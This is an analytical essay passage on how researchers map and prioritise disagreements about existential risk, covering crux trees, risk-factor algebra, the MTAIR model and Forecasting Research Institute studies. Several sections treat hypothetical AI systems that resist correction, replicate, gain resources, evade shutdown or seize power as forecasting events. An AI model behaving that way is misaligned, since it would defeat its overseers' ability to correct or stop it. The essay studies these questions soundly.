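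The tree contains no probabilities. Suppose one funder thinks 1% of collapses would be permanent and another thinks 30% would. They can both use the same tree, but only the second has much reason to pay for stores of seeds and tools for the sake of the distant future. They can use the tree to find this disagreement, but not to work out how much it matters compared with other disagreements. Aird hoped that later work would include diagrams of how the beliefs are related, systematic data on what people believe, and formal models that readers could use with their own answers.

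Aird's rule about disagreement keeps the list manageable, but it misses any question on which all longtermists share a false belief. His rule about unnoticed questions helps only once somebody has noticed them. He did include a branch on how likely it is that important risks and interventions remain undiscovered, and how often people have discovered new ones in the past. Data on past discoveries would also help in estimating how many of Bostrom's reversals are still to come.

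Sarah Weiler's *Cruxes for nuclear risk reduction efforts* (2022) covers a single field in more detail. Weiler worked on it during a ten-week fellowship with the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, and settled on a list of questions after trying several other kinds of map. She first tried to sort organisations by their approach to nuclear risk, but they described their strategies so vaguely that she could hardly tell them apart, and the four types she came up with seemed shallow. She then spent some time on a network of linked goals.

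Her four main questions go from the general to the specific:

1. How worthwhile is it to reduce nuclear risk, compared with other goals?
2. Which outcome should the work aim for?
3. Which strategies would best achieve that outcome?
4. Which interventions would best carry out those strategies?

Weiler identifies five broad strategies for making nuclear war less likely: complete disarmament, stable deterrence, norms against using nuclear weapons, changes to the security environment of nuclear-armed states, and better protection against accidents and theft. Someone who chooses disarmament still needs a plan for bringing it about.

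Weiler points out that answers lower on the list also affect the questions above them. If nobody can find a promising way to achieve an outcome, that is a reason to aim for a different one. An organisation that fixes its goals before looking at projects might commit to something it can't achieve, so it should probably go through the list more than once.

She and Aird both mapped the field carefully, but they divided up its goals quite differently. She also includes values that Aird's tree leaves out. Her possible outcomes include reducing the injustice between states with and without nuclear weapons, and ensuring that a particular country would win a nuclear war. Aird's later list, *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, has a category for work that serves the long-term future without being about nuclear risk, such as work with indirect benefits in other areas.

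Weiler also asks how anyone could know the answers. Controlled experiments on nuclear war are impossible, and history provides few relevant cases. She came to doubt that evidence-based policy is possible in this field, and she asks what to do if no available answer is better than chance. Well-meant measures can also backfire. For example, states that reduce their arsenals without disarming completely might feel more vulnerable and escalate more quickly in a crisis.

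Weiler was moderately confident that most people in the field should try to prevent nuclear war of any kind, instead of concentrating on the worst kinds or on preparing for the aftermath. She says she based this on a few weeks of reading, thinking and talking, without first working carefully through her own questions about method. Her example shows that a person can list questions and still reach a conclusion without working through them carefully.

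### Measuring a single factor

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses conditional probabilities to measure how much a factor matters. Let *X* be an existential catastrophe and *f* the level of some factor, such as the probability of a great-power war this century. The factor has a present level, *f*₀, and a lowest and a highest level that it could realistically reach, *f*ₘᵢₙ and *f*ₘₐₓ. Two differences are then of interest:

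Pr(*X* | *f*₀) − Pr(*X* | *f*ₘᵢₙ)

Pr(*X* | *f*ₘₐₓ) − Pr(*X* | *f*₀)

Three quantities describe how a risk factor affects existential risk. The first is the amount of existential risk the factor adds at present, which is also the most that anyone could gain by reducing it. The second is how much higher existential risk could get if the factor rose. The third is the slope of the curve at *f*₀, the factor's current level, which is the rate at which existential risk changes when the factor changes slightly. The slope is usually the relevant quantity for a small organisation. For a security factor, the slope is negative, and the gains come from raising the factor towards *f*ₘₐₓ.

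By Ord's estimates, this century's total risk of about 16.7% would fall to about 15% without any chance of a great-power war, so the possibility of war adds about 1.7 percentage points. To work out the other quantities, suppose that the probability of war is 30% and that it could rise to 60% if relations between the great powers became much worse. (These two figures are only for illustration.) If *a* is the existential risk given a war and *b* is the risk without one, then

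Pr(*X*) = *f*·*a* + (1 − *f*)·*b*

With *b* at 15% and the total at 16.7%, *a* is about 20.6%. If the probability of war rose to 60%, existential risk would rise to about 18.3%. The slope is *a* − *b*, or about 5.6 percentage points. A peace campaign that lowered the probability of war from 30% to 29% would therefore lower existential risk by about 0.056 percentage points, or one chance in 1,800. That would be an extraordinary achievement for a charity, but very hard to verify.

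The relationship is a straight line here because *f* is a probability, but for other factors it may be a curve. Cutting the world's nuclear arsenals from 12,000 warheads to 11,000 might hardly change the chance of a nuclear winter, while cutting them from 1,000 to zero would eliminate it. In that case, nuclear arsenals contribute a lot of risk in total, but the slope at the present level is almost flat. An organisation would also have to know how much its money could change the factor, which none of Ord's three quantities includes.

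Adding together the contributions of different factors can count the same risk twice. Suppose total existential risk is 10%. Four percentage points come from catastrophes that require both a great-power war and a breakdown of international cooperation, two from catastrophes that require only the war, and one from catastrophes that require only the breakdown. The remaining three points depend on neither. Preventing war would remove six points, and preserving cooperation would remove five. These add up to eleven points, which is more than the total risk, but doing both would remove only seven.

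Double counting also happens when factors are correlated. Imagine that relations between the great powers are equally likely to turn out good or bad:

| Relations | Chance of war | Existential risk without war | Existential risk with war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 5% | 9% |
| Bad | 50% | 15% | 19% |

In both cases, a war adds four percentage points to existential risk. But most wars happen when relations are bad, and everything else is more dangerous then too. Averaged over both cases, existential risk is 17.3% if there is a war and 8.6% if there isn't. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to war would overestimate its effect by more than a factor of two. If they then listed bad relations as a separate factor, they would count much of the same risk twice.

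To avoid this, the analyst has to compare what would happen if someone changed the factor with what would happen if they didn't. Nobody can observe both. Ord's figure for great-power war is a guess about such a comparison, and the algebra doesn't make it more reliable.

### Stages of a disaster

Knowing that war adds 1.7 points of risk doesn't help anyone decide where to intervene. Should a funder try to prevent the war, limit the damage or help the survivors? Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg (2020) take up this kind of question in *Defence in depth against human extinction*. A catastrophe must start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone before it can cause extinction. Humanity has a line of defence at each stage: prevention, response and resilience. Extinction requires all three to fail, so

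P(extinction) = P(starts) × P(becomes global | starts) × P(kills everyone | global)

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there is a 20% chance that someone releases an engineered pathogen this century, a 10% chance that the outbreak then becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. The probability of extinction is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. Much of Aird's branch on collapse belongs under the last of the three probabilities, which depends on whether scattered survivors could recover.

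Halving any of the three probabilities halves the risk of extinction. Lowering the last one from 1% to 0.5% reduces the risk as much as lowering the chance of a release from 20% to 10%, so the choice between them depends on what each would cost. The first improvements to a neglected line of defence are often cheaper than further improvements to a strong one, which is a reason to spread the effort. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three lines of defence.

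They also discuss risk factors that weaken these defences without threatening extinction directly. A great-power war could make people more willing to develop dangerous pathogens, stop countries from cooperating against an outbreak, and use up the supplies that survivors would need. Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a war, and the three defences fail with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 0.5% in peacetime and 40%, 30% and 5% in wartime. The risk of extinction is then 0.0025% in peacetime and 0.6% in wartime, or about 0.15% overall.

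If a different team of experts estimated each line of defence's average chance of failure across peace and war, their answers would be 17.5%, 11.25% and about 1.6%. Multiplying these gives 0.03%, roughly a fifth of the correct figure. The formula is right, but the later estimates don't take into account that the earlier defences have already failed, in which case there is probably a war on. An organisation that divides its research by department could easily make this mistake.

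This method suits extinction because a catastrophe either kills everyone or it doesn't. A permanent tyranny might come about through a long series of laws and appointments, with no obvious first accident and no moment at which it became global. Stages are harder to name for outcomes that are less like anything that has happened before.

In *Risk factors for s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2019) considers risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Because it is very hard to predict in detail how such suffering would come about, he looks for conditions that would make it more likely in many scenarios, much as a doctor can advise a patient to stop smoking without knowing which disease they would otherwise get. His factors include advanced technological capabilities, a lack of effort to prevent s-risks, inadequate security and law enforcement, and polarised values.

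Baumann is particularly worried about several of these factors occurring together, in which case it is hard to say how much of the risk comes from each. Advanced technology might add little danger in a society that can prevent its misuse and a lot in one that can't. In Ord's terms, the slope for one factor depends on the present levels of all the others. An organisation that measured its factors one at a time would have to measure them again whenever those levels changed.

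### Joining the hypotheses with arrows

Some researchers have tried to include these connections in the map itself. *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, is an early example. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends, and researchers were making many different arguments about why it might be hard. Cottier and Shah put the disputed hypotheses in boxes and drew arrows from each one to the scenarios and research approaches it supports.

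One box contains the question of whether the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans at almost all economically relevant mental tasks, will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal. People who answer yes have more reason to fear a superintelligent system that resists correction, and so to want something close to a proof that it is safe. People who answer no might instead expect a collection of separate AI services, and have more reason to think engineers can correct mistakes as they go. Those who find the idea of an agent too vague to answer yet can defer.

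Other boxes affect the same choice. One is about whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly, which would leave less opportunity to correct mistakes, whether or not the system is an agent. Another is about whether the machine learning methods of the time could scale up to AGI, which affects how far safety research on those methods would apply to the systems that matter most. Two researchers who disagree about their next project might find the hypothesis on which they differ by following the arrows backwards from their preferred approaches.

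Cottier and Shah included an idea only if it was closely connected to AI systems working against humans and someone had explained it well enough for them to find it plausible. They left out important premises that their colleagues mostly accepted, such as the claim that an AI system could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. Their map is therefore a good guide to what alignment researchers were arguing about in 2019 but a poor one to the case for worrying about AI, which rests partly on those premises.

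One commenter pointed out that the diagram covered accidents but not the deliberate misuse of AI, or how AI might make a nuclear war more likely. It also left out non-technical questions, such as whether AI researchers would be careful without outside pressure. Another commenter asked about a puzzling arrow between two of the boxes. The reply was that a few months had passed and the original reason was no longer certain, and that a different arrow might make sense but the connection was too weak to fit within the diagram's "clutter budget". A reader who sees no arrow between two boxes therefore can't tell whether they are unconnected or the connection was left out to save space.

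### Passing beliefs through a model

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to turn Cottier and Shah's diagram into a model that could use probabilities. The team reviewed the literature, consulted experts and built the model in Analytica, a program for analysing decisions. The inputs include progress in computer hardware, progress in neuroscience and analogies with human evolution. These feed into hypotheses about how people might build very capable AI and how quickly it might improve. The model ends in different kinds of catastrophe, including ones where an AI system or a coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and ones where humans gradually lose control without anyone seizing power.

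An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. A toy version with three hypotheses, using invented numbers, shows how this works:

- There is a 50% chance that the first very capable AI systems will be goal-directed agents.
- If they are, there is a 40% chance that AI will then improve extremely fast. If they aren't, the chance is 10%.
- If AI improves extremely fast, there is a 30% chance of catastrophe. If it doesn't, the chance is 5%.

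The probability of extremely fast improvement is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%, or 25%. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 5%, or 11.25%.

A user who disagrees can change the inputs. Someone who is certain that the systems will be agents gets a 15% chance of catastrophe, and someone who is certain that they won't be gets 7.5%. Someone who is certain about the speed of improvement gets either 30% or 5%, depending on the speed they expect. So the speed of improvement is the more important crux in this example, although it might be harder to settle. In a large model, the software can use Monte Carlo simulation instead of exact sums. It draws a random answer for each hypothesis according to its probability, works out the consequences, and repeats this thousands of times to see how often a catastrophe occurs.

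The team published a preliminary version in a series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, and acknowledged that most of the work on probabilities was still only planned. They expected readers to dispute both the hypotheses and the connections between them, and asked to hear about any important uncertainties that were missing. Users can deal with some of these disputes themselves by changing the probabilities. For example, someone who thinks the speed of improvement has nothing to do with agents can enter the same probability in both cases, so that the arrow has no effect. But users can't add a missing hypothesis this way.

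The arrows show how information about one hypothesis should affect beliefs about another, but they do not necessarily represent causes. A falling barometer is evidence that rain is coming, but holding the needle still would not prevent the rain. This limitation is serious for a funder, who wants to know what would happen if it changed something. The inflated estimate of the danger from war came from confusing the effect of learning that something is true with the effect of making it true.

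The MTAIR model also has no loops, so a hypothesis can't influence itself through other hypotheses. Strategic questions often do have loops. In Weiler's map, the choice of goal affects which strategies are worth considering, and the prospects of those strategies affect the choice of goal. Cottier and Shah noticed a loop in their own subject, where thinking of more feasible ways to build safe AGI with existing methods is itself some evidence that existing methods could lead to AGI. A modeller can break a loop into steps, with this year's beliefs affecting next year's choices, but each step makes the map larger.

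Experts in this field also disagree far more than experts usually do. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, a later product of the MTAIR project, compares them to two weather forecasters who give 15% and 80% chances of rain for the same day. It therefore adds a layer to the model for uncertainty about which expert's probabilities to believe, on top of the uncertainty about what will happen.

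If five of ten experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other five put it at 41%, their average is 21%, although none of them believes anything close to that. A funder who trusted them equally and had to decide today could reasonably use the average. But if there were time for research, the split would matter a lot, because finding out which group was right could change the whole budget. If all ten experts had said 21%, the average would be the same, but the funder would learn much less from comparing their views.

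### Having machines write the map

All this takes a lot of work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a thesis from May 2025, describes AMTAIR, an attempt to automate the work by extracting formal models from ordinary written arguments. The thesis's *Preface* credits the MTAIR team with showing that formal models of AI risk arguments were possible, "even if arduously manual". The main example in the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* is a model of AI risk that Joseph Carlsmith spent months building by hand, and which the MTAIR team later used to demonstrate its software.

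To do so, a program has to find the hypotheses in a text, work out how they are connected and give each one a table of conditional probabilities. Authors seldom provide these probabilities. In the toy model above, suppose an author had written only that AI would "probably" improve extremely fast if the systems were agents, perhaps without a precise number in mind. The chance of catastrophe is about 14% if the program reads "probably" as 60%, and 17.5% if it reads it as 90%.

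One way to check the results is to have a program read the same text that a human modeller worked from, then compare its model arrow by arrow with the one built by hand. This would test whether the program had represented the argument correctly, but not whether the argument was any good, since both models could accurately represent a bad argument.

The Longterm Wiki is closer to an encyclopedia. It comes from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a non-profit that developed software for making estimates. QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen, had language models write all of it, relying heavily on Anthropic's Claude Code. He aimed for roughly the outlook of a typical longtermist, with an emphasis on AI, and included many diagrams and numerical models. At one point in 2026, the wiki had 641 pages according to its front page, covering 62 risks, 123 approaches and policies, and 99 organisations.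 Each page has an importance rating.

Gooen estimated that a basic page cost about $3 to $6, and a more polished one perhaps $10 to $30. At the basic price, the whole wiki would have cost roughly $2,000 to $4,000. Checking it would cost much more, because someone who spent an hour on each page would need about 16 weeks of full-time work, and by then some pages would be out of date.

He warned readers that any percentage or grade without a citation might well be a guess by Claude. The warning is helpful, but people tend to copy numbers without the warnings attached to them. If an analyst later copies a guess from the wiki into a spreadsheet, there may be no reasoning behind it for anyone to examine. The analyst might also see the same guess on several pages and mistake the repetition for agreement between independent sources.

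Random checks would be an easy improvement. If a reviewer compared 100 randomly chosen claims with their cited sources and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such claims were wrong. But this works only for claims that have sources, and it wouldn't reveal risks missing from the wiki. A second language model could do some of the checking, although two models that learned from similar texts may well accept the same mistakes. The Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Ozzie Gooen* lists one of his projects, on using language models to evaluate longtermist strategy documents, which could help with the checking if people also test the evaluators against human experts.

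Somebody also has to stay to make the corrections. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026), Gooen announced that QURI would do no new research and have no full-time employees, as he was leaving to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. QURI had enough money to maintain its main software for at least four years. The Longterm Wiki is on neither his list of projects to keep running nor his list of projects to close.

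## How do researchers find the disagreements that matter most?

An organisation that has mapped hundreds of factors and questions still has to choose which question to study first. One way is to bring together informed people who disagree about what to do and look for the question that divides them.

### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches techniques for thinking more clearly. One is double crux, which Duncan Sabien explained on LessWrong in January 2017. Two people who disagree each look for their own cruxes, then try to find one they share, like the question of the crocodiles for the friends at the lake.

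Suppose two trustees of a foundation disagree about paying for a store of seeds to help the survivors of a collapse. Ana wants to pay because she thinks the seed in ordinary barns would soon be useless. Ben doesn't, because he thinks it would stay usable for years. Either would switch sides if they turned out to be wrong about the seed, so they can test whether old seed germinates instead of arguing about the fate of civilisation. But if Ben objects to the price, the test could change only Ana's mind, and they need to look for a question whose answer could change either of their minds.

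CFAR described its account of double crux as a "folk recipe". The method depends on both people being honest about what would change their minds and on finding something they can check. If they can't check the crux itself, they can look for observable evidence about it. With existential risk, the decisive evidence may be decades away or may arrive too late to be useful, so researchers have looked for events that could happen within a few years and would shift people's estimates at least a little.

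### A tournament that changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people can make better forecasts and use them in decisions. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and biology, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

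FRI published the results in 2023. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for nuclear war and biological risks, but the difference was greatest for AI. Over several months, neither group persuaded the other much.

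The groups were often closer about the near future than about the rest of the century. For example, experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. (Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both groups were too slow.)

Critics suggested that the debate hadn't been good enough to change minds. The blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that many participants might never have seen the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was probably too little to absorb them. One participant said they hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another said people contributed less as the tournament went on.

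### Twenty-two people and 250 possible cruxes

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations with a smaller group in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, FRI recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers or generalists with good knowledge of AI. The sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. FRI chose concerned participants it expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%.

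The two sides had eight weeks to understand each other and identify events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. The sceptics prepared by reading the case for worrying about AI. Every two weeks, each participant called someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views and suggested cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Together with FRI, they came up with about 250 ideas, from which FRI selected 33 for forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for forecasts of about an hour.

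By the end of the debate, each side could describe the other's best arguments much as the other side would have put them. But the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen only from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts gave policy responses to AI as the reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to take notice. Much of the small convergence therefore came from the news rather than the debate.

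This is moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't understood each other. It isn't conclusive, because a person can summarise an argument well without appreciating how strong it is.

The study also used a narrower definition of existential catastrophe than Ord's. It counted only extinction and collapses lasting at least a million years, in which fewer than a million people survived or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year. A permanent tyranny over billions of people would not have counted. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, so they may have been just as worried as before.

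### Scoring a question

FRI needed a way to rank the cruxes. A good crux has to be reasonably likely to happen and has to make a difference if it does. Rosenberg and colleagues used a score they called value of information, which measures how much someone expects an answer to reduce their uncertainty. In decision theory, the term instead means how much someone expects to gain from making a better choice.

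They gave the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. For her beliefs to be consistent, it must fall otherwise to

(20% − 0.35 × 28%) / 0.65 ≈ 15.7%

A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* is its entropy:

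*H*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

It is zero when *p* is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, Alice's present uncertainty is *H*(20%) = 0.2173. It will be 0.2575 if the event happens and 0.1887 if it doesn't, so she expects to be left with

0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 ≈ 0.2128

The value of the question is the difference, 0.0045, or about 2.1% of her original uncertainty. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of that uncertainty. By the study's standards, a 2.1% reduction made the question a good crux.

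The percentage lets researchers compare people with very different beliefs. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and thinks there is a 1% chance of an event that would raise it tenfold. In absolute terms, the question of whether that event will happen has about a seventieth of the value of Alice's question, but it removes 1.8% of the sceptic's uncertainty, nearly the same share as Alice's question removes of hers.

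Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently think a large increase is likely. A 20% chance of later raising it to 1% would by itself contribute 0.2 percentage points to their present estimate, twice what it actually is. This is one reason events before 2030 explained so little of the disagreement.

### What each side was waiting to see

The table below gives the median answers to some of the 33 questions. Each figure is the median of a different set of answers, so the figures in a row, unlike Alice's, may not be consistent with each other.

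| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' chance of it | Sceptics' risk estimate if it happens / if not | Concerned group's chance of it | Concerned group's risk estimate if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
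| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 5% | 2% / 23.8% |
| Major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% | 40% | 25% / 25% |
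| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

Both groups would be most influenced by people like themselves. The highest-scoring question for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. A change in the alignment researchers' views wouldn't have changed the median sceptic's estimate. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something that would change yours, so Rosenberg and colleagues thought that participants weren't simply following the crowd. That is sensible, but it gives a research organisation little to work on, because it doesn't identify what those people would have seen.

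The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether researchers could align AI. The sceptics doubted that anything could easily kill everyone, so they were more interested in lethal technologies and in real examples of AI seeking power. An organisation could therefore spend years on a question that one side thought vital without changing the other side's mind.

Some popular topics made little or no difference. A question about economic growth of 4% a year scored zero for the median person in both groups, partly because America has managed it before without AI. Whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was the best question for the concerned group. But across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less and four said neither. More accurate growth forecasts wouldn't settle this disagreement, because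 some took such growth as a sign of dangerously capable AI, while others thought it would show that people could control very capable AI well enough to profit from it.

The answers were not very stable either. When the concerned group spent ten minutes on a question about two AI disasters with increasing death tolls, the median participant said such disasters would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, lower than if the disasters didn't happen, perhaps because disasters on that scale might provoke governments to act. One participant still put the chance at 90%, and another put it at 6%.

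Like the arrows in the MTAIR model, these forecasts don't show what an event would cause. For example, a law requiring safety tests might reduce the danger from AI but also be evidence that AI had become frightening enough for politicians to pass it.

### The crux that would close a twentieth of the gap

A question can be informative without reducing disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how much the answer to each question would be expected to reduce disagreement within every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant, 121 pairs in all.

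The best question was the first in the table, about whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would conclude that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Either the longer or the shorter version of this question came top for 49 of the 121 pairs.

The pair in the middle of the ranking were a sceptic and a concerned participant, to whom FRI gave the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate would rise to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they didn't, Blake's estimate would hardly change but Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

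Blake put the chance that evaluators would find the abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Combining their odds gives about 22%. At that probability, the average gap between their forecasts after they learn the answer is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction was 5.35%, which Rosenberg and colleagues translated into 1.2 points.

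So the best short-term crux would close about a twentieth of the gap, mostly because the concerned side would become less worried if the event didn't happen. Very little of the expected agreement comes from the sceptics becoming more worried, because they think the event is very unlikely.

Each person also expects the evidence to move the other's estimate but, on average, not their own. If Yael expected on balance to become less worried, she should already have lowered her estimate. The average gap would stay at 22.7 points by Yael's probabilities and fall to about 20.9 by Blake's. Two people can therefore agree on a test while each expects the result to support their own view.

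Other answers would move people's estimates further apart. Riley, another concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if the alignment researchers halved their estimates, and to 33.8% if the researchers didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so the expected gap between Riley and Claire grew by about a tenth.

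### Getting better questions from experts

The participants in this study might have missed the best cruxes. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried a more systematic way of producing them. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They first asked each person for the probability that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then for an event that was at least 10% likely and would considerably change this estimate. They could then suppose that the event had happened and look for the next one, which produced a tree of events instead of a tree of questions like Aird's.

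McCaslin and colleagues turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. For example, "administrative disempowerment" would count as having happened if AI systems in some country froze the assets of at least 1% of its people for more than a year, or prevented at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election. The full definition includes several similar conditions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction risk.

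The researchers compared 13 interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten website questions. The best interview question, about AI causing large numbers of deaths by 2050 without an effective response, would remove 6.3% of a superforecaster's uncertainty on average. The question about administrative disempowerment by 2030 would remove 3.6%. The best website question, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, would remove 0.28%.

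Among questions ending in 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Concrete harm from AI accounted for 7% of the websites' questions, compared with 20% of those from the interviews.

The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, whose users choose questions for many reasons and aren't usually trying to predict extinction. Only eight people provided the scores, all fairly sceptical about AI risk. The experts, who were much more worried, seemed to care more about advanced capabilities and alignment. Still, a question that removes 3.6% of someone's uncertainty leaves most of it in place, so better interviews didn't solve the problem Rosenberg and colleagues had found.

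The method also takes a lot of work. The researchers needed more than 20 interviews, and then had to write 75 questions carefully enough for a stranger to judge the outcome. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shortening the interviews and taking only one or two questions from each, or having language models do some of the work. In August 2024, FRI put four of the best questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus, in its *Conditional Trees* (2024) series. Anyone can forecast the events there and estimate how each would affect the chance of extinction, although the main question doesn't close until 2100.

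### What later evidence can settle

Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on these overall, so the results don't show which group to believe about 2100. Even if one group had clearly done better, that might not have settled the question, since most evidence about forecasting skill concerns events no more than two years away.

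The short-term cruxes have deadlines in 2030, some on 1 January and the one about replication on 31 December. Before then, they can only resolve "yes", so counting the early results would give a distorted picture. A period in which nothing happens is also weak evidence. If Yael's 31.5% probability were spread evenly over the years to 2030, and half that time passed without evaluators finding the abilities, it should fall to about 19%, and her estimate of catastrophe would fall from 22.9% to about 21.5%.

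Whether a serious incident settles a question depends on the question's exact wording. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers would be alarming, but it wouldn't settle the question about replication, which requires evaluators to conclude that leading systems can plan effective ways to replicate, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory.

Another of the sceptics' best cruxes is closer to such a case. It is whether developers will try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, costing at least $10 million, after it seeks power. Autonomous hacking counts as power-seeking, and so does taking large amounts of computing power. But a developer might pause the system, add safeguards and restart it, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether that was an attempt to disable it. In 2023, the median sceptic expected to move to 0.2% if the answer were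 yes, and the median concerned participant to 30%, so one dramatic incident would probably produce less agreement than some people expect.

Rapid progress in AI capabilities wouldn't change the sceptics' risk estimates much either. Their median forecast was a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, compared with 10% for the concerned group. The median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. A sceptic who has watched AI improve at mathematics since 2023 and isn't any more worried is therefore being consistent with these forecasts.

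The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) now tracks opinion on AI over time through a three-year project, which it introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month, the panel surveys superforecasters, members of the public, and experts, including computer scientists and economists. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's early summary, reports that experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how large those effects would be and how soon they would come.

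FRI corrected its report after readers found an error in how it had presented one of the first questions, which offered a choice between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. FRI had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later vote, which isn't the same as asking how likely each outcome was. Someone certain that 70% of the panel will vote for slow progress would answer 70%. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that everybody will would give the same answer, even though only the first person is sure that slow progress will win the vote.

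By spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters on the panel for Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* had similar expectations about when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming it arrived by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, although the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts on the Mathematical Olympiad.

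Both may still underestimate the pace of progress. FRI says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The panel doesn't show that the two sides of the 2023 study have converged, because its experts come from many fields and aren't mainly people worried about extinction. People can also agree about dates while disagreeing about something more important. In 2023, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But their estimates of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe differed by more than a hundredfold.

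A later round of the panel, which FRI describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, included a question on the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population. Repeating that question each year would give better evidence of convergence than timelines do. The best test would be to check whether the original 22 people had changed their minds in the way they predicted.

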